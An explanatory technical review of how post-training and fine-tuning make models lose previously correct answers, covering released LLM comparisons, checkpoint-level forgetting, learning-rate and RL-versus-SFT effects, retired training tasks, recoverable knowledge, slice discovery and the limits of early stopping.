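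Most earlier studies that Harmon and colleagues review report heavy forgetting, including a drop of about 10 points on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The losses in the table are often smaller, even though they count every lost answer, not just the net drop. One likely reason is that earlier experiments often trained models on one narrow task after another, while the developers of released models mix many kinds of data. Developers are also unlikely to release a much worse version, so post-training can probably do more damage than is visible in released models.

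Within a family, larger models mostly lost less. The s1.1 models lost 7.7%, 5.3% and 3.9% at 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. Stern and colleagues found the opposite for ConvNeXt image classifiers, although part of the difference may be that larger language models answer more consistently.

### Culture and knowledge

Harmon and colleagues sorted the questions into nine categories and found that losses after instruction tuning and reasoning training were concentrated in two, which they call culture and knowledge. These figures are gains minus losses, in percentage points:

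| Model after training | All questions | Culture | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | +0.9 | −8.7 | −18.3 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | +0.6 | −21.4 | −9.8 | +12.0 |
| QwQ 32B | +4.9 | −12.8 | −4.2 | +21.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | +6.1 | −26.2 | −0.9 | +31.7 |

All four models improved overall but became much worse in at least one category. This looks like the kind of regional loss that an average hides, but there are three reasons to be careful with this result.

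The category names are broader than their contents. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and recommending a film similar to those on a list. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The liberal arts category, which covers 19 exam subjects such as world history and law, is arguably a better test of cultural knowledge, and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models lost only 5.3% to 8.7% there. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks because they showed similar patterns of loss and gain, which makes the categories look more different from one another than they would if they had been chosen in advance.

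The third reason is that the prompts differed. A base model often doesn't answer in the required form unless the prompt includes some solved questions, so Harmon and colleagues included several. They gave the post-trained models instructions but no solved questions, so a drop in the film task could come from the missing examples. On the MMLU questions, the base models also had to answer without reasoning first, which probably inflates the gains in maths.

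Comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model avoid this, because both versions get the same kind of prompt. In these comparisons, the knowledge category usually improved when training used little data. LIMO gained 7.5% on culture and lost 3.7%. But OpenThinker3 7B lost 16.4% on culture and gained 4.0%, while its overall accuracy rose by 1.3 points. The loss has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so a decline that large is probably real. It is a better example of a hidden regional loss than any of the four in the table, though it concerns films and sport rather than culture in general.

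### Answers that come and go during training

Comparing two released models doesn't show what happened during the training between them. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) evaluated the endpoints and the checkpoints in between, mainly on mathematics.

Researchers compared 13 released reasoning models with their predecessors. OpenR1-7B raised accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 42.5% to 56.6%, but got 9.2% of the problems wrong that its predecessor had got right. It must therefore have newly solved 23.3% of the problems, while keeping about 78% of its predecessor's correct answers. Averaged over three tests, the 13 models lost correct answers on between 6.1% and 16.0% of the questions. The two highest figures come from small models whose accuracy fell on all three tests. Among the models whose average accuracy rose,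 the largest loss was 12.6%.

They then trained three Qwen2.5 models themselves on 4,000 maths problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, and saved eight checkpoints per run. They defined two scores:

- The **ever-correct score** is the share of questions that at least one checkpoint answers correctly.
- The **temporal forgetting score** is the ever-correct score minus the final model's accuracy, or the share of questions that some checkpoint got right and the final model gets wrong.

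After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 39.7% of OlympiadBench problems, but it had solved 58.7% of them at one checkpoint or another. The difference, 19.0%, is its temporal forgetting score. Across models and the three main tests, the score ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. In the abstract, Li and colleagues describe this range as a share of final errors, but in their tables it is a share of all questions. As a share of final errors, the range is about 17% to 75%.

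The highest temporal forgetting scores all come from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, and guessing alone could produce them. A model that guesses at random would get a question wrong at all eight checkpoints with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so it would be "ever correct" on about 90% of the questions. Its final accuracy would be 25%, giving it a temporal forgetting score of 65% even though it never knew any of the answers. The real models scored lower than this on both measures, with ever-correct scores of 65% to 81% and temporal forgetting scores of 39% to 56%.

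Guessing can also explain the losses between released models on GPQA. DeepScaleR-1.5B's predecessor scored 35.4%, so lucky guesses alone would give a false loss of (1 − 0.354) / 4, or 16.2%. The measured loss was 15.7%.

Lucky guesses are rare on OlympiadBench and MATH-500 because most of their problems aren't multiple choice, but answers to borderline problems can still flip between right and wrong. Under Wang's curve, an unchanged model with OpenR1's accuracy would lose correct answers on about 12% of OlympiadBench problems from one attempt to another, more than the 9.2% that OpenR1 lost. Whenever a released model's accuracy rose on either test, its loss was below the corresponding limit from the curve.

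The curve also predicts high ever-correct scores for a model that never changes. With 39.7% accuracy and eight attempts per problem, such a model would solve about 71% of OlympiadBench at least once, compared with the measured 58.7%. On MATH-500, where the same Qwen2.5-7B run ended at 73.8% accuracy, the predicted score is about 94% and the measured score is 89.6%.

This comparison may overstate the noise, because Wang fitted the curve to randomly drawn answers, while Li and colleagues always took the most probable token. Two checkpoints can still pick different tokens early in a long solution and end up with different answers, but nobody has measured how often this happens, so these scores can't separate forgetting from noise.

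Repeated sampling gives better evidence. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers from every checkpoint for each problem in AIME, a mathematics competition, and found that success rates on individual problems changed during training. With a total of 64 answers per problem, sampling from all eight checkpoints solved over 19 percentage points more of the 2024 problems than sampling from the final checkpoint alone. If the model had never changed, spreading the answers across checkpoints would have gained nothing. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about six problems, but the final model does seem to have become less likely to solve them.

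### How hard and on what the model trains

Cho and colleagues varied only the learning rate. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for one epoch on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, where the model must decide whether a Chinese text is for, against or neutral on a topic. They then tested it on the same four unrelated tasks as in their medical experiment.

| Learning rate | New task, points | Mean of four old tasks, points | Worst old task, points | Retention on old tasks |
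|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the model gained nearly ten points on the new task and lost almost 18% of its correct answers on the old ones. Mean accuracy on the old tasks fell by only three points, because new correct answers offset much of the loss. At 10⁻⁶, accuracy averaged equally across all five tasks rose by half a point, although accuracy on one task fell by nearly ten points and the model lost about a tenth of its old correct answers. At 10⁻⁵, training failed, since accuracy fell even on the new task.

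The lowest rate did best on both measures, so learning the new task did not require the damage seen at the higher rates. However, each row averages only two runs, and the gain of 3.3 points in the second row has a standard error of 5.1. The retention figures are less noisy and fall with every increase in the rate.

A learning rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. In a separate experiment with five seeds, Qwen3-4B learned the same task at 10⁻⁵, the rate at which the smaller model broke down. It gained about 28 points on C-STANCE and lost an average of 4.3 points across the four old tasks. Results also depend on the new task. In another comparison, Qwen3.5-4B improved by about six points on the arithmetic problems after medical training but by only about one point after training on C-STANCE.

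The kind of training may matter as much as the learning rate. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama and Qwen models on the same tasks, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The tasks were following instructions, answering MMLU questions and reaching a target number by arithmetic. They measured the fall in average accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Reinforcement learning improved the target task with no noticeable fall elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting in every comparison. Lowering its learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then didn't reach the same performance on the target task, even after five times as many epochs. In Cho and colleagues' results, by contrast, the lowest rate also gave the largest gain.

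Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to whose answers the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own current answers, so updates mostly strengthen what it already sometimes does. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates answers from elsewhere, some of which it would almost never have given, and this takes probability away from its old behaviour. To test this explanation, they generated fresh answers from the model at the start of every epoch and fine-tuned on those, which greatly reduced forgetting. Answers generated only once, before training, were not enough. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which many reinforcement learning methods include, made little difference in most cases.

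Harmon and colleagues found similar losses after both kinds of training, but they compared released models that also differed in data and starting point. Those differences could easily have masked a difference between the methods. Chen and colleagues' experiment is better suited to comparing the methods, although it measures only average accuracy, which can hide lost answers.

### Tasks a model no longer practises

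A model trained with reinforcement learning can still lose competence on tasks that drop out of the training data. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix bugs in real software projects, using 7,500 tasks that each came with tests to check the fix. At every update, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. If all eight attempts at a task succeeded, the training program permanently removed that task. This saves computation, since the model learns nothing from a task it always solves.

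Retirement makes the average reward hard to read. As the easy tasks leave, the live tasks get harder on average, and the reward falls even if the model hasn't got worse. Liu and colleagues therefore credited every retired task with a reward of 1:

**adjusted reward = (*m* + (*D* − *m*) × average reward on live tasks) / *D***

where *D* is the number of tasks and *m* the number retired. Between steps 250 and 450, this figure fell only slightly, from 0.636 to 0.614. Over the same steps, the model's score on the separate SWE-bench Verified tasks fell from 64.2% to 55.6%. By step 450 the program had retired 48% of the tasks, so most of the 0.614 was credit for tasks that nobody had checked again.

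To find out what had happened to the retired tasks, Liu and colleagues took 300 tasks from each of three sources, all retired by step 350. They had the step-350 and step-500 models each attempt every task four times. They repeated this with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the same tasks with the same settings.

| Source of retired tasks | 4B, step 350 | 4B, step 500 | 9B, step 350 | 9B, step 500 |
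|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The smaller model lost ten to twelve points on tasks it had mastered. Lucky retirements can't explain the fall, because the score should then have already been low at step 350. Some retirements could still have been luck, since a task that the model solves 80% of the time has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row. If every retired task had scored 0.85 at step 500, the adjusted reward would have been about 0.07 too high.

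Like a validation example, a retired task does not affect the weight updates. Neither training statistic could reveal the loss, because the average over live tasks excluded the retired ones and the adjusted reward assumed the model could still solve them. A developer who followed only the training reward would therefore have missed it. The separate test did reveal a problem, so accuracy on new examples was not what hid this loss.

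The larger model retired nearly as many tasks and could still solve them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to retain the tasks it had mastered while learning the remaining difficult ones. That is plausible, but they did only one training run per model size for this comparison. Their standard errors account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs.

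### Erased or no longer shown

In several of these cases, at least some of the knowledge behind a lost answer seems to remain in the weights, which matters to anyone trying to recover that answer.

The simplest failures are in the format of the answer. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that the Nemotron code models sometimes put their answers inside Python code or replied with a number when the test required a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4% of the questions, sometimes produced random text in several languages. Forgetting looked severe when they tested code-trained models with a chat prompt and no examples, but much of it disappeared when the prompt included solved examples. A user who gets Python instead of an answer is still worse off, but the model hasn't lost the fact that the question asks about.

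Malformed or cut-off output also explains part of the Arctic-SWE result. Attempts that end this way score −1, and on the R2E-Gym tasks they rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Without the penalty, the smaller model's success rate fell from about 95.5% to 87.4%. Malformed or cut-off output accounts for about two of those eight points, and the other six come from attempts in valid form that didn't fix the bug.

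Harmon and colleagues' tables also show a recovery that they don't discuss. Corrected for guessing, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy in the knowledge category fell from 76.9% for the base model to 57.9% after instruction tuning, then rose to 69.0% after further training on s1.1, a small set of reasoning examples. The 7B and 32B versions also fell after instruction tuning, but ended slightly above their base models after the s1.1 training. So small a set is unlikely to have retaught the missing answers, so instruction tuning had probably made the models worse at showing what they could do on these questions. But the figures are totals, and the regained answers may not be the ones that were lost. In the culture category, accuracy fell further after the s1.1 training at all three sizes.

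*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* investigates how knowledge can disappear from a model's answers and return without the model being retrained on it. Its experiments use invented biographies so that the researchers know exactly which facts a model has seen. A small language model first learned two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists of words. It then trained only on new facts, whose answers came from the same list as B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered during this training, and then slowly declined.

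The explanation starts from what the facts have in common. Every question about a hometown, for instance, has the same wording apart from the name, so the model's internal representations of these questions overlap. Let α be the size of the shared part and δ the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their representations. Early in training, the representation *h* of any old fact then changes at roughly the rate

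**d*h*/d*t* ≈ −α δ.**

Everything on the right is the same for every old fact, so the model's predictions for all of them shift together towards the list of words that the new answers come from. For the facts in A, words from the wrong list now rank above the right answer. But for most of these facts, the right answer still ranks first among the words in its own list.

Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift becomes a hindrance. A normalisation step in the network keeps each representation at a fixed length, so a large shared part shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Training then reduces the shift, and the old answers reappear. Meanwhile, smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. Subtracting the common shift from the model's outputs eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

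The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. After training on random facts about invented people, the model lost real facts and then partly regained them. After training on facts about real products, it never regained them by itself. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. So even a loss that persists to the end of training need not mean that the knowledge is gone. This result covers only one model and one kind of knowledge, and the edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts. It is unknown whether reasoning or programming skills that seem lost can also remain in the model.

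A model that handles both text and images shows a temporary loss and a lasting one side by side. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, trained Janus-Pro-7B on Welsh text, then on anime pictures, then on medical text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

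| After training on | Welsh perplexity | General English perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 40.7 | 13.7 | 48.1% |
| Welsh text | 9.6 | 12.2 | 47.7% |
| then anime pictures | 4,634 | 229.8 | 47.2% |
| then medical text | 40.8 | 12.1 | 47.7% |

The picture training badly damaged the model's ability to predict text in either language, but a developer who watched only its MMLU score would have missed this because the score hardly changed. MMLU only requires the model to choose among four options, which it could still rank about as well as before.

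Training on medical text then brought general English back completely, so the model can't have lost most of that ability. Welsh returned only to its level before any Welsh training. More of the first training survived when medicine came first and Welsh last. Perplexity on medical text ended at 10.9, compared with 12.8 for the original model and 12.1 for a model trained only on Welsh. Colasurdo and colleagues ran most of these steps with a single seed, so the difference between the two orders could be chance, but general English returned in both.

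## Finding the regions where losses gather

A list of lost examples is most useful when a developer can tell what the examples have in common, because the developer can then collect more data of that kind or warn users about it. If the validation set has labels for class, topic or background, the developer can find this out by comparing accuracy across the labeled groups. Without such labels, the developer has to search for the groups and can mistake patterns in noise for real damage.

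### Groups that already have labels

When the groups are known, the developer plots each group's accuracy at every checkpoint and reports how far its final accuracy is below its highest. In the worked example, the group of 200 scored 90% at epoch 60 and 40% at the end, a drop of at least 50 points. The developer measures each group's drop from its own peak because groups peak at different times.

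Tamajo and colleagues divide the drop in a class's accuracy by its starting accuracy. A class that falls from 40% to 20% then gets the same score as one that falls from 90% to 45%, because each has lost half its accuracy. Unlike retention, this score measures net change, so gains on some examples in a class can still hide losses on others.

### How chance exaggerates a group's loss

At 90% accuracy, a group of 50 validation examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4 percentage points. This noise is more misleading when a developer looks at many groups and picks the worst. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 100 such groups. In the worst-scoring group, it will typically get about 11 of the 50 examples wrong and score 78%, even though that group is no harder than the others.

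Measuring from each group's best epoch exaggerates losses further, because the best epoch is partly a lucky one. Since every checkpoint answers the same 50 examples, this luck is mostly flicker in the answers. Under the curve that Wang fitted to language models, flicker alone would make the group's score vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 20 independent checkpoints would then be about 5.6 points above the true value, so a group that never changed would seem to have lost 5.6 points. Among 100 unchanged groups, the largest apparent drop would be around 14 points. (Checkpoints from one run agree more than independent ones, so the real figures should be smaller.)

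There are several remedies, and they work best together:

- **Pool checkpoints.** If the developer averages the 20 checkpoints in four blocks of five before looking for the peak, the expected false drop falls from 5.6 points to about 1.4. Pooling also smooths out short swings between opposing groups. It does nothing about having only 50 examples.
- **Use a second held-out set.** The developer picks the suspicious group and its best epoch on one set, then measures the drop on another. Luck that influenced the choice mostly doesn't carry over.
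- **Correct for the number of comparisons.** Testing 100 unchanged groups at the 5% level produces about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups. A group of 50 with an expected accuracy of 90% would then have to get 14 examples wrong, a score of 72%, before it counted as worse.

Bonferroni is strict and will miss moderate losses in small groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares both with α-investing, which benefits from testing the most suspicious groups first. *FreaAI* (2021) points out that when two groups have the same low accuracy, the larger one is stronger evidence of a problem.

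### Classes harmed by compression and augmentation

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are groups of this size, with 50 validation images each. Several well-known studies compared class accuracies before and after a change to the network or its training. They do not follow a model through time, but the arithmetic is the same, and they show how much accuracy on single classes can change while the average barely moves.

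In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) shrank networks by pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, or by storing the weights with fewer bits. They trained 30 networks for each setting and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than average.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
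|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46% | 119 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |

With each class tested at the 5% level, about 50 of the 1,000 would show a "significant" shift by chance. The 16-bit and 30% rows are therefore hardly distinguishable from noise, but the 170 classes that shifted when average accuracy fell by 0.8 points are far more than chance would produce. Some of these classes gained relative to the average, but the falls were larger than the rises, so the harm was more concentrated than the benefit.

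Hooker and colleagues also listed the images for which the most common answer among the 30 networks changed, and found 2,193 at 50% pruning. Rounding weights to 16 bits, which hardly alters a network, still changed the most common answer for 2,019 images, so most of the 2,193 were probably borderline. People who checked a sample from this kind of list judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images, compared with 9% of other images.

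Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, can have similar effects. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on random crops and varied the minimum crop size. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. These figures are averages over 20 runs, so training noise cannot explain the drops.

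Those two classes are extreme, and it is less clear how many others were harmed. A test at the 95% level flagged 4.5% of classes as doing no better with cropping, but it would flag about 5% by chance if cropping made no difference to any class. At the 99% level, it flagged 2.6%, compared with about 1% expected by chance, which is better evidence of harm.

The effect also appeared in classes that ImageNet's validation set doesn't contain. When Balestriero and colleagues reused the networks to classify wildlife photographs, training only a new final layer, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%. That class was one of 10,000, so selection probably explains part of the size of the drop.

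Much of the apparent damage on ImageNet was a problem with the labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored similar networks with labels that accept more than one right answer per image. Accuracy on the 50 most affected classes fell by 5% under the original labels but by only 1% under the new ones. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy under the new labels.

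With the new labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points of accuracy, compared with 83 under the old labels. Even 37 may be an overcount, because Kirichenko and colleagues measured each drop from the class's best augmentation setting, and with 50 images per class, that setting will often have scored highest partly by chance.

They also looked at which wrong labels had replaced the right ones. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label pictures of wheels "car". Balestriero and colleagues had tried limiting augmentation to the classes that benefited from it, but the other classes still declined. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping for classes such as "car", and accuracy on the harmed classes improved by 2.5%. A developer who finds a declining group should record which wrong labels the model now gives it, since the cause may lie in a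 different group.

More recently, *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applied group-by-group comparison to systems built on language models. It divides software repair tasks into groups on which the old system behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change of prompt or model, it runs a few tasks from each group and uses logs of the system's steps to rank the groups by how likely performance on them is to have got worse. This found the groups with losses sooner than checking them in random order. The method is meant to reduce testing costs, and its ranking only predicts where the losses are, so confirming them still requires running the full set of tasks.

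### A harmed group without a label

All these comparisons require labelled groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe hidden stratification, where a labelled class contains subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. Poor results on one of these subgroups can disappear into the class average.

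Their main case is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. While reviewing the errors, a radiologist noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had one, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors were already treating. The model performed badly on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on detection.

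Hidden stratification can occur without any loss over time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested finished models, and this model may have been poor at untreated cases from the start. But a developer looking for lost competence also doesn't know which groups to compare.

Experts can label likely subgroups in advance, but they will miss the ones they don't think of, and results for rare subgroups are imprecise. One model for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure comes from about four missed cases.

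### Searching for unlabelled regions

One way to search is to cluster examples by the model's features, the numbers in its last internal layer before the answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered all the test images of a class using k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. They then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

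*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures: networks learn to ignore variation irrelevant to the label. A model's features may therefore contain little information about factors such as scanner settings.

But a network can't do much worse on one group than another if it represents both in the same way. A lemma in Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, limits the gap. Take two groups within one class, and let ε be the largest difference, over all sets of feature values, between the two groups' probabilities of having features in that set. Whatever the final layer does, each group's accuracy must be within ε of the accuracy for the whole class. If a group is 50 percentage points below its class average, ε must be at least 0.5, so the final model's features must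 partly separate that group from the rest of the class. K-means can still miss the group, because it clusters images by their largest differences, which may be unrelated to the errors.

Clustering only the lost examples helps, since a small group can supply most of the mistakes. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work this out for a network that relies on a shortcut, such as telling water birds from land birds by the background. Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of the data and the wrong one for 5%, and the network follows it 98% of the time. The share of errors that come from the 5% group is then

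(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 72%.

Many lost examples probably belong to no region, so the choice of clustering method matters. *VISLIX* (2025) clusters the errors of vision models with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense areas and leaves isolated points out, whereas k-means would assign every example to a cluster.

For text, a simple pattern can sometimes describe a region exactly. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reports that a text filter matching three nonexistent operators caught 35% of the errors a Qwen model made when writing a type of compiler code. The best three filters together caught 51.7%. These were errors at one point in time, but a developer could also search lost answers for such patterns.

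The developer can also use the example-by-example record to group examples by when their losses rise. *FailureScope* (2026) does something similar across models instead of checkpoints, grouping tasks largely by which language models fail them. Of the resulting clusters, 86.7% contain tasks from more than one benchmark, so they cut across the obvious topic labels. With checkpoints, a new learning rate can also make unrelated examples flip together, so it helps to subtract the average change at each checkpoint before grouping, and to check whether the same examples move together in another training run.

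### One slice-discovery method step by step

Slice-discovery methods search automatically for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, turn the two requirements, high loss and similarity, into a single optimisation problem:

1. A separate pretrained model, such as CLIP, converts each of the *n* validation examples into a list of numbers. The model under examination supplies each example's loss, ℓᵢ.
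2. A program links each example to its *k* nearest neighbours, setting *q*ᵢⱼ = 1 if example *j* is among the nearest neighbours of example *i*, and 0 otherwise.
3. An optimiser gives each example a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that maximise **Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ**, while the weights add up to at most α*n*.
4. The α*n* examples with the largest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the developer removes these examples and repeats the procedure.

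The sum with ℓᵢ favours examples with high loss, and the sum with *q*ᵢⱼ favours sets of neighbours. λ controls the balance between them, and α is the slice's share of the data.

To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues used a benchmark of 886 cases in which the researchers already know which group a network handles badly. Precision@10 is the share of the slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the true group:

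| Kind of true group | Yu and colleagues' method | Domino, an earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Defined by a misleading correlation | 47.4% | 36.2% |
| Rare in training | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Many wrong labels | 60.6% | 51.7% |

So even the better method gets about half of its top ten wrong on average, but it can still produce a useful hint. On photographs of celebrities, a network recognised blond hair in 76.4% of the people who had it, but in only 33.8% of the blond people in the slice. A random sample of images from that slice contained only men.

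*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher precision, between 78% and 100% on four datasets, while k-means scored between 5% and 21%. The method clusters only the model's errors, comparing them by the named concepts the model predicts as an intermediate step, such as "medium size" or "lake". This requires concept labels and a model built to use them. The scoring is also more lenient than Yu and colleagues', because it matches each true group to the best of several discovered slices.

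Both methods examine a single model, so they find regions where it fails now, including regions it never handled well. But Yu and colleagues' method accepts any number for each example, and a developer could replace ℓᵢ with the rise in loss since an earlier checkpoint. Yu and colleagues did not test this, so the precision figures may not apply.

Whatever the method, the description of a slice needs checking. A program might return 40 failed photographs that all show animals in snow but leave out 300 similar ones that the model still gets right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models that fail on a discovered slice often do not fail on the full set of examples that fit the slice's description. The developer should therefore collect every example that fits, preferably from data not used in the search, and compare the accuracy of both checkpoints on those examples.

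### Testing whether the losses are regional

Before searching for regions, it makes sense to test whether the lost examples are more clustered than chance would make them. Yu and colleagues' neighbour links provide a suitable measure, which they call compactness: the number of links between members of a set, divided by the size of the set. A test could work as follows:

1. Take all the examples that were right at the earlier checkpoint, since only those could be lost, and link each one to its ten nearest neighbours among them.
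2. Compute the compactness of the lost examples.
3. Draw 1,000 random sets of the same size from the same examples, matched for difficulty. For each lost example, a random set contains one from the same class to which the earlier checkpoint gave a similar probability of being right.
4. Count how many of the random sets are at least as compact as the lost examples. If fewer than 5% are, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the clustering.

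Matching is essential because hard examples tend to lie near one another. Pictures of cats that look like dogs have similar features, and random flicker will flip more of them than of clear pictures. In the worked example, the model lost 500 of 8,000 correct answers, so an unmatched random set of 500 would have an expected compactness of 10 × 499 / 7,999, or about 0.62. If the lost examples scored 1.5, they would look strongly clustered, but if the matched sets averaged 1.4, nearly all of that clustering would come from difficulty. If the matched sets instead averaged 0.8 and none exceeded 1.0, the losses would be regional.

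The difficulty estimate should come from the earlier checkpoint, ideally averaged over several runs. Matching on the final model's probabilities would remove the change the developer wants to detect.

In a related test, FailureScope shuffles each model's results across tasks 1,000 times, keeping the model's overall pass rate, and finds that the real clusters are much tighter than shuffled results would produce. But shuffling also erases the difference between easy and hard tasks, so shared difficulty could account for some of the result. GPT-6 Astra's failures were also far from independent in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers. The model passed 66.7% of the individual checks and passed every check in 28.7% of tasks, about twice the 13.8% that independent failures would give. The benchmark also compares each model with the others on the same tasks, to separate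 the model's own pattern of failure from the difficulty of the tasks.

When losses cluster, the developer still has to count the gains around each cluster, because a region has declined only if its losses outnumber its gains by more than expected by chance.

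## Why early stopping does not solve the problem

A developer who finds a region where the model did better halfway through training than at the end could stop training halfway. Early stopping is easy to implement and saves computation, but the usual version tracks average accuracy, so it can't react to a loss that the average hides. Tracking the accuracy of each known group works better, but it requires group labels, and the developer still has to choose one stopping point for the whole model.

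### The patience rule

Early stopping with patience works as follows:

1. Choose a validation measure, the smallest improvement that counts (say 0.1 points) and a patience (say 10 epochs).
2. After each epoch, compute the measure. If it beats the best value so far by at least the smallest improvement, save the weights and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
3. When the counter reaches the patience, stop and return the saved weights.

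Some developers instead train for the full number of epochs, save every checkpoint and pick the best one afterwards. This takes more computation, but they can't miss a late improvement.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy after training returns an earlier one only if the model has since lost more correct answers than it has gained. In the worked example it hasn't, so the developer would keep the final model. The patience rule would also let training continue, unless accuracy stalled for longer than the patience period. Using validation loss instead doesn't remove the weakness, because that loss is also an average over examples.

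When the training labels are clean, there may be no sensible point at which to stop early. Stephenson and Lee (*When and how epochwise double descent happens*, 2021) trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10, ten times each. When all the training labels were correct, test error kept falling at every width. Stern and colleagues' clean-label run on CIFAR-100 also ended almost at its best accuracy, even though the network had lost some answers it previously got right.

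A developer could stop training before average accuracy peaks, but the model would then be substantially less accurate overall. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared full training with a conventional early stop that roughly halved the computation. Stopping early reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 68.7% on CIFAR-100.

### One stopping time for regions that peak at different times

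Suppose 95% of the validation examples belong to a large group on which the model is still improving, and 5% belong to a small group on which it is getting worse:

| | Share of examples | Accuracy at epoch 20 | Accuracy at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Small group | 5% | 85% | 60% |
| Average | | 80.25% | 88.5% |

Average accuracy rises by 8.25 points while accuracy on the small group falls by 25. In a validation set of 10,000, going back to epoch 20 would recover 125 correct answers in the small group but lose 950 in the large one. A stopping rule based on average accuracy will never choose epoch 20, because the later model gets 825 more answers right overall.

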